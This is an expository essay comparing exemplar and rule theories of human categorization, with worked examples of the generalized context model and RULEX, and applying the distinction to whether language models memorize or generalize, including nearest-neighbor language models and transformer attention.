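# Exemplar and rule theories of categorization, and whether language models memorize or generalize

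## What it means to answer from memory, from similar examples or from a rule

Exemplar theories and rule theories are competing explanations of how people sort unfamiliar things into categories. On an exemplar theory, a person compares the new thing with particular remembered examples and gives it the label of those it most resembles. On a rule theory, the person checks whether the new thing meets a general condition. Psychologists have argued over the two since the late 1970s, mostly through laboratory experiments with invented categories. Researchers now have a very similar argument about large language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge quantities of text), usually over whether a model memorizes or reasons.

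A school arithmetic problem can illustrate the difference between answering from memory, from similar examples and from a rule. James sends a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he sends in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. The problem comes from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 such problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example.

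A model could have arrived at 624 in at least three ways. In verbatim lookup, its training text contained this very problem and its answer, and the model returns 624 only because the wording matches exactly. In exemplar generalization, the training text contained similar problems, about letters or parcels or weekly chores, and the model draws on their answers and worked solutions. In rule use, the model applies a stored condition more general than any single problem: if an amount recurs, multiply it by the number of times it recurs.

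If the letters are four pages long instead, the right answer is 832. Verbatim lookup finds no stored answer to this new problem. A crude exemplar process that copies the answer of the nearest stored problem still gives 624. A better one that copies the worked solution and swaps in the new number gives 832, as does the multiplication rule. All of these processes give 624 on the original problem, so that answer alone can't show which one produced it.

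### Rules, prototypes and exemplars

Categorization means "treating different things as the same", as Lupyan (2026) puts it in the encyclopedia article *Categorization*. A kitchen chair and an office chair look different, but both count as chairs. *Categorization and Concepts*, by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, distinguishes a category, which is the set of things that go together in this way, from a concept, which is the idea in somebody's head that picks them out. Generalization means applying what one learned from past cases to a new case. Even recognizing the next apple requires some generalization, since no two apples are exactly alike. It also requires abstraction, which means setting some features aside, as we ignore a thing's shape when we call it red.

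Plato and Aristotle treated category membership as all or nothing, decided by whether a thing met the defining conditions. Experimental psychologists of the 1950s built this classical view into their materials. In work published in 1956, Jerome Bruner and colleagues laid out cards that varied in the shape, color and number of their figures and in their borders. A participant picked cards one at a time, and the experimenter said whether each fitted a hidden rule, until the participant worked out the rule. Bruner's group took this as evidence that people learn concepts by forming and testing hypotheses, not by passively absorbing associations as behaviorists held. Through the 1960s, other researchers ranked rules by difficulty and found that people learn "white and square" more easily than "if white then square", which is easier than "white if and only if square".

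Rules like these suit cards better than ordinary words. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of "game". No definition includes roulette and professional baseball but excludes wars and debates. People disagree about whether a stroke is a disease, and when Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked the same people such questions twice in a 1978 study, many contradicted their earlier answers. People also think some members of a category are better examples of it than others; almost everyone considers a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for instance.

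Eleanor Rosch centered her research in the 1970s on this last fact. Rosch and Mervis report that people reliably rate how well a member fits their idea of the category, and that these ratings predict how they perform on other tasks, such as how fast they confirm that a robin is a bird. The typical members are those that share the most attributes with other members of the category and the fewest with members of competing categories.

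Many psychologists explained such findings by a prototype, a stored summary of the category. The summary can be a list of the most common features or an average, and these can differ. For four lizards with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches, the most common length is 3 inches and the average is 4. The best-known evidence came from Michael Posner and Steven Keele, who in 1968 trained people to classify dot patterns made by randomly shifting the dots of an original pattern. People never saw the original during training, but they later classified it better than they classified other new patterns, so they seemed to have worked out the average themselves.

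In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch defined prototypes by people's judgments of which cases are clearest. She denied that this amounts to a theory of what the mind stores, and was more careful about the distinction than many who cite her. She wrote that a person might learn which birds are typical by counting attributes, or by storing a set of examples and matching new birds to those.

*Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) proposes a model in which learners judge category membership from exemplars alone. An exemplar is a specific example that the learner has stored with its label. A new item retrieves stored exemplars to the degree that it resembles them, and their labels determine the response.

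Their illustration uses four-digit codes, with each digit standing for a feature such as color or shape. Suppose a person has learned that 1110 and 1010 belong to category A, while 0001 and 1100 belong to category B, but attended mainly to the first two digits and so remembers the others incompletely. For example, the person remembers 1100 only as 110?. Shown the new item 1101, the person will most likely retrieve 110?, which matches it on every remembered digit, and answer B. The next closest match is 111?, the remembered form of 1110, which differs in one digit and would lead to the answer A. This process uses no rule or average, yet it can also explain the dot patterns, because the unseen original resembles many of the stored patterns. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model (GCM), now the standard exemplar model, expresses this kind of comparison in formulas.

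### Two questions about the match

By the 1990s, "rule" and "similarity" were used so loosely that each kind of theory could seem to include the other. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) tried to distinguish them by how knowledge is used. They show that content can't separate the two, with rules as general statements and examples as particular ones, because the same general statement can be used in both ways. Somebody who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a monkey that has just walked in, or use it to guess, by similarity, that gorillas like bananas.

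Hahn and Chater look at how people match stored knowledge to a new item. Suppose the item is a large, brown, furry animal that barks and has teeth. One person has the rule "if something barks and is furry, then it is a dog", finds that the animal meets both conditions, and calls it a dog. Another remembers many labeled animals, finds that the most similar one was a dog, and also calls it a dog. Hahn and Chater find two differences between these people. The first person's match is strict, meaning that the condition either holds or fails, while the second person's is partial and can be better or worse. The rule is also more abstract than the new item, whereas the remembered animals are just as detailed. These two distinctions give four possible combinations.

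| | Stored knowledge as specific as the item | Stored knowledge more abstract than the item |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | "Memory bank" (verbatim lookup) | Rule |
| Partial match | Similarity to stored instances (exemplar generalization) | Prototype as a list of core features |

A rule can cover new cases because it leaves out some details. The dog rule doesn't mention size or color, and "furry" covers both short and long fur. A rule's condition must be strictly met as a whole, but an animal may not need every feature it lists. Hahn and Chater therefore count "at least two of long legs, angular body and spots" as a rule, since an animal either has at least two of these features or does not.

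A learner that relies on similar examples, by contrast, stores each example in full detail, and a new item only has to be close to a stored one. The learner can still give a yes-or-no answer, for instance by adopting the label of the nearest example, so such an answer isn't evidence that it used a rule.

The memory bank stores items without abstraction and requires a strict match. It amounts to a set of rules that each fit only one item, so it cannot answer anything new. Hahn and Chater set it aside for that reason. Psychologists generally can do the same, because they study what people do with new things.

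Partial match to an abstraction is the least settled of the four. A prototype belongs here if it is a list of core features and a new item must have enough of them, but no particular one. Whether this kind of match counts as similarity depends on the theory of similarity. Amos Tversky's contrast model can compare any two lists of features, including an item's and a category's. Geometric models treat items as points in a space and abstractions as regions, and they don't define a distance between a point and a region. A prototype made by averaging dot patterns is as specific as any other dot pattern, so comparing a new pattern with it is ordinary similarity.

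Abstraction in this scheme is always relative to the item. A rule can be very detailed if the items are even more detailed, and a similarity comparison can use something as abstract as the logical form of a sentence. So evidence that a person or a network has abstract representations is not by itself evidence that they use rules.

### Following a rule and fitting one

Hahn and Chater distinguish behavior that a rule merely describes from behavior in which someone follows a rule, meaning that a stored representation of the rule helps cause the behavior. They illustrate this with two old examples. Newton's laws describe how planets move, but planets have no stored representation of those laws, whereas a motorist stops at a red light because of something the motorist knows about red lights. Without this distinction the debate would be empty, because an observer can write down a rule for any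 regular behavior. The same distinction applies to similarity, since similar rocks make similar splashes without anything comparing the rocks.

The dispute is therefore about causes inside the learner, but most experiments record only answers. Two processes that give identical answers can still differ in how a learner acquires them, how easily they change and how well they hold up under noise. Hahn and Chater think the distinction is useful because of these differences.

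### What a language model stores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it computes, to make that token slightly more probable. Backpropagation calculates which way to adjust each weight. Pretraining repeats this process over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training adjusts the weights further, for example by training the model on sample answers of the kind the developer wants.

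Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, did this with an invented language of 250 tokens in five groups of 50. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on it. Every token from group M is followed immediately by a token from group N, which allows 2,500 pairs, but the training text contained only some of them. A model that gives high probability to one of the missing pairs has done more than memorize the pairs it saw. It might have something like the rule "N follows M", or it might be relying on the pair's resemblance to the many trained pairs that share one of its tokens.

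In-weights information is what a model learned in training, and in-context information is what the prompt contains, meaning the text a user supplies along with the question. The two are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues, for example, put five worked problems from GSM8K's training portion in front of every test question. Those five are exemplars in the plainest sense because they are present word for word while the model computes its answer, whereas the weights contain no such readable list.

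Hahn and Chater argue that backpropagation networks are neither rule-based nor similarity-based. The network keeps no past inputs to compare with the new one, and it doesn't match its weights against the input; activity just flows through them. Similar inputs do tend to give similar outputs, but on this account that doesn't require a comparison, just as similar rocks make similar splashes without being compared. This view fits a modern language model less well than the networks of 1998. Such a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text, so something of past inputs survives in the weights, and examples in a prompt are plainly available for comparison. Even if a model answers as an exemplar model would, the claim that it stores exemplars and consults them needs evidence from inside the network.

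Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, are public, so they can end up in the text that developers collect from the internet. Contamination can happen during pretraining or post-training. Developers commonly delete training passages that share long runs of words with a benchmark, which catches copies but tends to miss paraphrases.

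### What "memorize or reason" runs together

People usually ask whether a language model memorizes or generalizes because they are worried about contamination. Zhang and colleagues contrast "true reasoning ability" with repeating answers the model has already seen. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says that models get many benchmark answers right "through memorization rather than through the reasoning process". In both cases "memorization" suggests the memory bank, a store that is useless for anything new. Exemplar generalization uses the same store but allows partial matches, so old examples can be used to answer new questions. Goldstone and colleagues make the same point about people, who use stored patterns to handle both repeated and new ones.

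*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes a rewording of all 1,319 GSM8K test questions that keeps every number and final answer, so that a model cannot answer by matching text it has memorized verbatim. But a model that had stored an original question and its answer could still recognize the reworded question as nearly the same and return the stored answer without doing any arithmetic. A correct answer to the paraphrase therefore rules out exact lookup, but it could come from either similarity or a rule.

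Current research defines generalization in conflicting ways. Wang and colleagues define memorization as knowledge of specific data points, and generalization as knowledge of the process that produced the data. *LECAT* (2026) defines generalization as applying category knowledge to members the model has not seen. A pure exemplar learner knows only specific data points but can still categorize unseen members, so it would count as memorizing by the first definition and generalizing by the second. This matters for language models because *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that they generalize mainly by analogy to stored examples.

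It is also not clear that judging by similarity is separate from reasoning. Hahn and Chater give the example of law, which uses both statutes and precedents. A judge who decides a case by its similarity to an earlier one is using a stored example, and lawyers call this legal reasoning.

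## How exemplar models and rule models classify an item

To make definite predictions, an exemplar theory needs a way to measure similarity and a way to turn similarities into a response. Nosofsky's GCM provides both in three formulas. It treats each item as a point in a space whose dimensions are features such as color and size. For simple laboratory items, researchers can assign the coordinates directly, such as 0 for green and 1 for purple. For other items, they use multidimensional scaling, which arranges the points so that the distances between them reflect people's similarity ratings or how often people mistake one item for another. Wills, in *Models of Categorization*, compares this to working out the relative positions of towns from the distances between them.

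### Distance, similarity and response

The first formula gives the distance between a new item x and a stored exemplar y:

d = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

To calculate the distance between two items, an exemplar model multiplies their difference on each dimension by an attention weight, w, and adds the results. The weights add up to 1, so a learner who attends more to color must attend less to something else. The sum of the weighted differences is called the city-block distance because it is like the length of a walk along a grid of streets. City-block distance suits features that people can easily attend to one at a time. For features that are hard to separate, such as the hue and saturation of a color, modelers usually use straight-line distance instead.

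The second formula turns distance into similarity:

s = exp(−c·d)

Identical items have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls exponentially toward 0 as the distance grows. Each further mismatch therefore multiplies the similarity by another fraction. The sensitivity, c, sets how fast similarity falls. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992) point out in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules* that this exponential fall reproduces the multiplication rule in Medin and Schaffer's original context model.

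The third formula adds up the new item's similarities to all the exemplars of category A, giving a total S(A), does the same for category B, and compares the totals:

P(A) = S(A)^γ / (S(A)^γ + S(B)^γ)

When the response scaling γ is 1, the probability of answering A is just A's share of the total similarity.

Suppose a learner has studied three colored shapes with made-up names. A green diamond is a dax, while a purple circle and a purple diamond are both feps. The test item is a green circle. Let both attention weights be 0.5, with c = 4 and γ = 1.

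| Stored exemplar | Label | Differs from the green circle in | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | dax | shape | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| Purple circle | fep | color | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| Purple diamond | fep | color and shape | 1 | 0.018 |

The probability of "dax" is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.135 + 0.018), or 0.47. The green circle resembles one dax and one fep equally, and the other fep slightly, so "fep" is slightly more probable under the model. The rule "green means dax" also fits everything the learner has studied, but it gives "dax" with probability 1.

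### What the parameters do

If attention is split equally between color and shape, the model doesn't favor "dax" here at any value of c. At c = 0 all items are equally similar, so the probability of "dax" is 1/3, the share of daxes among the stored exemplars. As c increases, the probability rises toward 1/2 but never exceeds it. The model does favor "dax" when most of the attention is on color.

Sensitivity makes a bigger difference to the studied items. For the green diamond, the probability of "dax" is 0.87 at c = 4 and 0.99 at c = 10. At very high sensitivity, the model labels studied items almost perfectly, and new items have practically zero similarity to any stored item. This is close to verbatim lookup, except that the third formula still divides one tiny number by another and so always produces an answer. That answer is the label of the nearest exemplar, or a tie between several.

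Response scaling changes how consistently the learner picks the category with the larger total. In the example, raising γ from 1 to 10 lowers the probability of "dax" from 0.47 to 0.22, because "fep" had the slightly larger total. Modelers added this parameter because people choose the better-supported category more consistently than γ = 1 allows. Its psychological meaning is less clear. Navarro's *On the Interaction Between Exemplar-Based Concepts and a Response Scaling Process* discusses three interpretations, which place its effect in the decision, in the similarity between item and category, or in the stored representation itself. Under the third interpretation, a high γ is partly an assumption about what people store, so a good fit with a high γ is weaker support for plain exemplar storage.

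The attention weights have the best experimental support. *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* (Nosofsky, 1989) used 16 semicircles, each with one of four sizes and a radial line at one of four angles. One group of students learned to identify each semicircle, and Nosofsky used their mistakes to work out its position in the space. Other groups learned to sort the semicircles into two categories, under four schemes. Nosofsky then predicted their responses by estimating only the sensitivity, an attention weight and a bias toward one of the labels.

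The predictions were accurate only when attention could change with the scheme. In one scheme, where only the angle mattered, one new semicircle closely resembled a studied member of category 2 but had an angle typical of category 1. The model would put it in category 2 if attention were equal, but puts it in category 1 when attention goes to the angle. Nosofsky analyzed only the students who reached a set accuracy, 41 of 83 in the angle task, so the result describes people who had learned the task fairly well.

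### Repeated items and unseen prototypes

If the learner sees the green diamond twice and stores it twice, its similarity counts twice, and the probability of "dax" for the green circle rises from 0.47 to 0.64. Exemplar models are therefore sensitive to how often an item has occurred, even when the repetition adds no information about the category. Under the rule "green means dax", the probability is 1 whether the learner sees the diamond once or twice.

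People don't use frequency quite as this simple version predicts. Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower taught people to diagnose two fictitious diseases, one three times as common as the other. One symptom occurred in 60% of patients with the rare disease and 20% of those with the common one, so patients with that symptom were split evenly between the two diseases. People judged the probability that a patient with the symptom had the rare disease to be well over 50%. An exemplar model that simply adds a copy for each patient predicts a probability between 25% and 50%, depending on its similarity setting.

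Nosofsky and colleagues kept the exemplars but changed how they gain influence. In their network, each exemplar has an adjustable link to each category, and the links change only to the extent that the current prediction is wrong. Another copy of a well-learned item therefore changes the links very little. Of the models they compared across two experiments, only this one reproduced all the main qualitative results. Exemplar models are still sensitive to frequency, but how sensitive they are depends on how they learn.

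The GCM can also classify a prototype it has never stored better than the items it has stored. Suppose category A consists of the codes 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and category B of 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. The prototype 1111 is not stored, but it differs from every member of A in only one digit and from every member of B in three. The stored code 0111 matches itself exactly, but it differs in two digits from the other three members of A and also from three members of B. With equal attention, c = 4 and γ = 1, the model puts 1111 in category A with probability 0.88, and 0111 with probability 0.77. The advantage shrinks as sensitivity (c) rises, because a stored item's match with itself then outweighs its similarity to all the other items.

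### Searching for a rule and storing exceptions

Rule models fell out of favor in the 1970s. They returned in the 1990s, partly because storing every example seemed to require so much memory. One of the best known is RULEX, short for "rule plus exception". Nosofsky himself published it with Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley in 1994. Navarro (2005) describes its steps in *Analyzing the RULEX model of category learning*.

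RULEX starts with a rule about a single feature and keeps it until the first error. Suppose the learner sees the green diamond, learns that it is a dax, and adopts the rule "diamonds are daxes, circles are feps". The purple circle fits this rule, but the purple diamond contradicts it, so the learner drops the rule and tries color. "Green means dax, purple means fep" makes no errors, so the learner stops searching. If the learner then sees a green circle, they say "dax", apart from a small chance of a slip.

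How long a bad rule lasts is partly luck. Navarro shows that if a rule is right for k of n items and the items come up at random, its first error falls on trial t with probability ((n − k)/n) × (k/n)^(t−1). The shape rule is right for two of the three items, so it has a one in three chance of failing on the first trial and about a 13% chance of making no error in the first five. Two simulated learners who see the same items in different orders can therefore hold different rules for a while, or permanently if the categories allow more than one acceptable rule.

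If no single feature separates the categories perfectly, the learner in RULEX looks for a single-feature rule that works fairly well or a rule that combines two features, and chance decides which of these comes first. The learner now tests each candidate rule over a trial period, dropping it if its accuracy falls below a lax threshold and adopting it permanently if its final accuracy passes a stricter one. When the adopted rule misclassifies an item, the learner may store that item as an exception with its correct label, and this becomes less likely with each exception already in memory. If no rule is good enough, the learner stores items without one.

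RULEX is a rule model in how it handles new items, but its exceptions allow for people memorizing particular items. In Navarro's version, an exception is one complete item and applies only when that item comes up again, which makes it verbatim lookup in Hahn and Chater's scheme. The original version also allowed less specific exceptions that could cover several items.

### Rules for word forms

Colored shapes have a handful of features that the experimenter chose. Words are harder to classify by rule, because a rule could refer to any stretch of sound. The Minimal Generalization Learner, which the linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes developed in the early 2000s, builds its rules from the words themselves.

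The learner begins with pairs such as "miss" and "missed" and makes a rule for each word. The past tense of "miss" adds a t sound, so the first rule is "add t after *miss*". "Press" gives "add t after *press*". The learner then compares the two rules, starting where the change happens and working outward. Both words end in s, so it keeps the s. The vowels differ, but both are short and made at the front of the mouth, so it keeps only those properties. It drops everything before the vowel. The new rule is "add t after any word ending in a short front vowel and s".

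When the learner compares this rule with "laugh" and "laughed", it forms a broader one, because s and f are both hissing sounds made without the voice. Adding "jump" extends the rule to any voiceless consonant. That rule is too broad, since "want" also ends in a voiceless consonant but its past tense is "wanted". The learner keeps all of these rules and scores each by dividing its hits (the words it gets right) by its scope (the words it applies to). It also lowers the scores of rules with little evidence, so a rule that is right for five words out of five gets about 0.83, while one that is right for a thousand out of a thousand gets 0.999. For a new verb, each possible past tense gets the score of the best rule that produces it.

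The Minimal Generalization Learner applies its rules strictly, but its preferences are graded because they depend on each rule's track record. In the GCM, they depend on how close the new word is to each stored one. Albright and Hayes pointed out a testable difference between the two kinds of model. In an exemplar model, a new verb can get support from several known verbs that each resemble it in a different way, one in its first consonant, another in its vowel. The Minimal Generalization Learner ignores such resemblances, because all the words that support a rule must share the property the rule specifies. It also counts each verb once, however often people use it. Researchers have since fitted both models to word formation in GPT-J, an openly available language model.

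### Models that mix the two

Gregory Ashby and colleagues (1998) proposed that people have two competing systems for categorizing. Their model is called COVIS, short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems". The verbal system tests rules that people can put into words, the simplest being a cutoff on one dimension. The implicit system gradually learns a boundary that can combine several dimensions. The system that produces the response varies from trial to trial.

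"Rule" here covers only what a person could easily state, which is narrower than in Hahn and Chater's scheme. Wills explains the restriction with shapes that vary in size and angle. "Small and obtuse" is easy to say and apply, but a diagonal boundary would be something like "more obtuse than it is large", which compares quantities in different units. He notes, however, that the category of prime numbers seems to depend on a rule even though no boundary in a space of features describes it.

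ATRIUM, by Michael Erickson and John Kruschke (1998), combines rules about single dimensions with an exemplar network much like the GCM. Both parts produce an answer for every item, and a gate sets how much each one counts. The gate learns which part to rely on for which items, so the model can use a rule for most of a category and stored examples near known exceptions. In the dax example, where the rule gives 1 and the exemplars give 0.47, a gate that weights them equally would give 0.73.

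Mixed models fit a wide range of results, partly because they have more parameters to adjust, which also makes them harder to refute. A mixture can match almost any probability between the one the rule predicts and the one the exemplars predict, so evidence for it has to come from a pattern across items that neither part could produce alone. Wills complains that nobody compares the competing models across a broad range of findings, and that the field has no consensus on which is best.

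### Six problems that every model must explain

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a set of category-learning problems that modelers still use as a standard test. The problems use eight items, which are all the combinations of three two-valued features (such as large or small, black or white, and square or triangular). The many ways to split these items into two categories of four reduce to six types if we ignore which feature is which. People learned Type I fastest and Type II next. Types III, IV and V were harder and about equal, and Type VI was hardest.

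Each item appears in the table as a three-digit code. The last two columns give the GCM's average probability of classifying the eight studied items correctly when c = 4 and γ = 1. The first of these columns uses equal attention to the three features, and the second uses the attention weights that maximize the average.

| Type | Members of category A | What separates the categories | GCM, equal attention | GCM, best attention |
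|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | First digit | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | Whether the first two digits match | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | First digit, with two exceptions | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | Majority of zeros or of ones | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | First digit, with two exceptions | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | Whether the number of ones is even | 0.60 | 0.60 |

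A model that compares items with each category's average can't solve Type II, because both categories average halfway between 0 and 1 on every digit. The same is true of Type VI.

An exemplar model with equal attention can solve Type II, but it makes the problem too hard. Most of each item's closest neighbors belong to the other category, so Type II comes out as only the fifth easiest of the six. Ignoring the third digit makes 000 and 001 identical, along with every other pair that differs only in that digit, and raises the score from 0.67 to 0.79. Types IV and VI gain nothing from shifting attention, because all three digits matter equally in them. With the best attention weights, the model's order of difficulty matches people's. So the GCM can account for the result only by assuming that learners find out which features to ignore, and its three formulas don't explain how. Kruschke tried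 to explain this with ALCOVE, an exemplar network that adjusts its attention weights after errors.

In RULEX, the order of difficulty depends on how long the learner searches for a rule and how much is left to memorize. A single-feature rule solves Type I. Type II needs a rule on two features, which the learner reaches only after single-feature rules have failed. In Types III, IV and V, a rule on the first digit correctly classifies six of the eight items, and the learner memorizes the two exceptions. In Type VI, no rule on one or two features does better than chance, so the learner has to memorize every item.

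Both models get the main result right, but for different reasons. In a later experiment, published in 1996, Nosofsky and Palmeri used colors that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find hard to attend to separately. Type II lost its advantage over Types III and IV. The GCM predicts this if people can no longer ignore the irrelevant feature. A rule model can explain it too, by supposing that people can't easily state rules about features they can't pick out.

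### Language models that look up neighbors

Jäkel (2008) showed that the GCM is closely related to kernel logistic regression, a statistical method that also classifies new cases by their weighted similarity to training examples. The clearest case of an exemplar computation in language models is the nearest-neighbor language model, or kNN-LM. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built it in *Generalization through Memorization* by adding an explicit memory to an ordinary language model.

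They ran a trained language model over a text collection once more. At every word, they stored the vector of numbers that the model computes from the preceding context, together with the word that actually came next. For a collection of 103 million words, this gives 103 million stored pairs. When the system later has to predict a word, it computes the vector for the new context and finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to it. Each neighbor adds exp(−d) to the score of the word that followed it, where d is the squared straight-line distance between the vectors. Dividing by the total turns the scores into probabilities. The system then mixes these with the ordinary model's probabilities:

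p = λ·p(neighbors) + (1 − λ)·p(model)

This is nearly the GCM, with contexts as exemplars and next words as category labels, but it uses squared distance, uses only the nearest exemplars, and mixes in predictions from a second source.

Adding the memory lowered perplexity on a Wikipedia benchmark from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the memory contained only text that the model had already trained on. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. In another test, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million words and gave it a memory of 3 billion words. Its perplexity was 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a model trained on all 3 billion words. The gains were largest for names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. Matching on short runs of identical words barely helped, so the benefit depended on the model's learned representation of which contexts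 are similar.

Not all of the gain comes from remembering examples. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) traced the gain to the lookup's use of a different internal vector from the one the model normally predicts with, the approximate search for neighbors, and a temperature setting that controls how sharply the closest neighbors dominate. They used these findings to improve an ordinary model without giving it any explicit memory. The temperature has the same role as sensitivity in the GCM, and in practice these systems are close to the high-sensitivity end. According to *Memory Decoder* (2025), the neighbors typically give nonzero probability to only two or three of the 50,257 possible tokens.

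Exemplars can help even with something as abstract as grammar. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which got the higher probability. Ordinary models did much worse when the sentences contained rare words, although the grammar was the same. On relative clauses, adding a memory of training text raised the accuracy of the 2019 model GPT-2 XL from 41% to 70% for rare words and from 89% to 95% for common ones. Stored examples with the same sentence structure helped most, while those similar only in meaning did little. The gap between rare and common words narrowed but didn't close, as one would expect if the models' grammatical knowledge remained partly tied to particular words.

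Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added memories of general text or of mathematics textbooks to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy generally improved slightly on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, but mostly fell on reasoning tasks that require combining several facts. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, Llama 2's accuracy dropped from 14.8% to 13.5% with the mathematics memory and to 12.1% with the general one. The other two models changed less, and one improved a little.

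One example asks how many musical instruments someone has, given three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The model alone correctly answered 11, but with the memory it answered 10. The retrieved contexts were all followed by numbers unrelated to instruments, such as the completion time of a route.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether poor retrieval was the only problem by making sure the correct answer was always among the neighbors. Accuracy on one set of questions about Wikipedia articles rose from 25% to 50%, so better retrieval helped a lot, but half the answers were still wrong. The models were small by current standards, and many of the differences were only a point or so. The experiment also tested only a crude exemplar process, which copies the next word from a similar context. It doesn't show how well a process that adapts whole worked solutions would do.

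### Attention over the prompt

A kNN-LM needs an added memory, but ordinary transformers already contain a computation that looks like the GCM. An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. To process the current token, the head takes the dot product q·k of that token's query q with the key k of each token it can attend to. The dot product is larger when the vectors point the same way. The head then uses a softmax to convert the dot products to weights that are proportional to exp(β·q·k), where β is an inverse temperature, and that add up to 1. Its output is the average of the values under those weights.

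The connection to the GCM takes one line of algebra. Because |q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2q·k, where |q| is the length of q,

exp(β·q·k) = exp(−β|q − k|²/2) × exp(β|q|²/2) × exp(β|k|²/2)

The factor containing only |q| is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are normalized to add up to 1. If all keys have the same length, the last factor cancels too. Each key's weight is then its similarity to the query, which falls exponentially with squared distance, divided by the sum of the similarities for all keys. This is the GCM with squared distance, γ = 1 and a sensitivity of β/2. If the keys differ in length, longer ones get extra weight, as though the learner had stored those exemplars more strongly.

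In the dax example, an attention head can give "dax" the same probability as the GCM does. Suppose a prompt lists the three labeled shapes, and the head represents each shape by two numbers, one for color and one for shape, each +1 or −1. The green circle is (1, 1). Its dot product is 0 with the green diamond (1, −1), 0 with the purple circle (−1, 1), and −2 with the purple diamond (−1, −1). With β = 1, the unnormalized weights are 1, 1 and 0.135. If the values are the labels, "dax" gets 1/2.135, or 0.47.

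*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) confirms in simulations that responses under softmax attention grow exponentially with similarity, until one item dominates. Under linear attention, a variant without the softmax, they grow linearly. Psychologists have found the exponential form in people and animals, and call it Shepard's law. Attention also resembles memory models other than the GCM. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) derives a similar correspondence with Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, which retrieves whatever was stored within a certain distance of a cue.

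In *Attention over noisy examples*, Alemanno (2026) worked out what one such attention step does when it receives only distorted copies of hidden patterns. The setup is close to Posner and Keele's dot-pattern experiment. In one illustration, the keys are 16 noisy copies of each of 20 hidden patterns of 1,000 binary pixels, and the query is a new noisy copy of one of them. When β is low, the other patterns together outweigh the right one. At intermediate values, the weight spreads over the 16 copies of the right pattern, and their average recovers the original about as well as a majority vote could. When β is high, nearly all the weight goes to the closest copy, and the output is that copy. Depending on β, the same mechanism can produce something like a prototype or something like verbatim lookup. On two standard sets of real images, though, classification was most accurate at values of β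 beyond the point where the weight collapses onto single examples, so this collapse need not harm generalization.

The likeness between the GCM and attention covers one step of one attention head, applied to what is in the prompt. A transformer's training examples are not among the keys, so the algebra doesn't show that a model uses them when it answers a question without examples. "Attention" also means different things in the two models. An attention weight in a transformer sets how much one stored item counts, so it corresponds to the GCM's normalized similarity. The GCM's attention weights set how much each feature counts, and correspond more closely to the learned transformations that produce the queries and keys.

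The two differ most in those transformations. In the GCM, an item is always at least as similar to itself as to anything else, and similarity is the same in both directions. A transformer computes queries and keys differently, so neither property has to hold, and a head can learn to attend to the previous word or the start of a sentence instead of anything similar. In a real prompt, the shape and its label are separate tokens, so an earlier layer would have to copy information about the shape to the label. Later layers process the output further and could apply a rule to it. A head could also learn to represent only the color of each shape. With a high β, it would then distinguish green from purple almost as strictly as a rule does, though it would still compute only similarities to examples.

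## Why exemplar and rule models can predict the same behavior

An attention head that represents only the color of each shape compares examples, yet its answers look like those of somebody who applies a color rule. Hahn and Chater describe a construction that extends this overlap to every possible rule. Take a rule R that gives an answer for each item, and define the distance between two items x and y as follows:

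D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y), and D(x, y) = 1 otherwise

Suppose the distance between two items is 0 if a rule puts them in the same category and 1 if it doesn't. If the rule sorts whole numbers into even and odd, then 4 and 1,986 are at distance 0, while 4 and 5 are at distance 1. A learner who remembers only that 4 is even and 5 is odd, and who gives each new number the label of the closer example, classifies every number correctly. Formally, this learner uses only two stored examples and a measure of similarity.

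Conversely, one can describe a person who classifies by similarity as following a rule for computing it, because the GCM's three formulas are instructions that somebody could write down and follow. If both descriptions are always available, no experiment could favor either theory.

### Why the abstract argument fails

Hahn and Chater reply that D doesn't measure similarity. Similarity depends on the properties two things share, comes in degrees, and is greatest when the things are identical. D depends on only one property, the rule's answer, has just two values, and makes 4 as similar to 1,986 as to itself. The learner would also have to know whether 1,986 is even before working out its distance from 4, so the construction still requires the rule.

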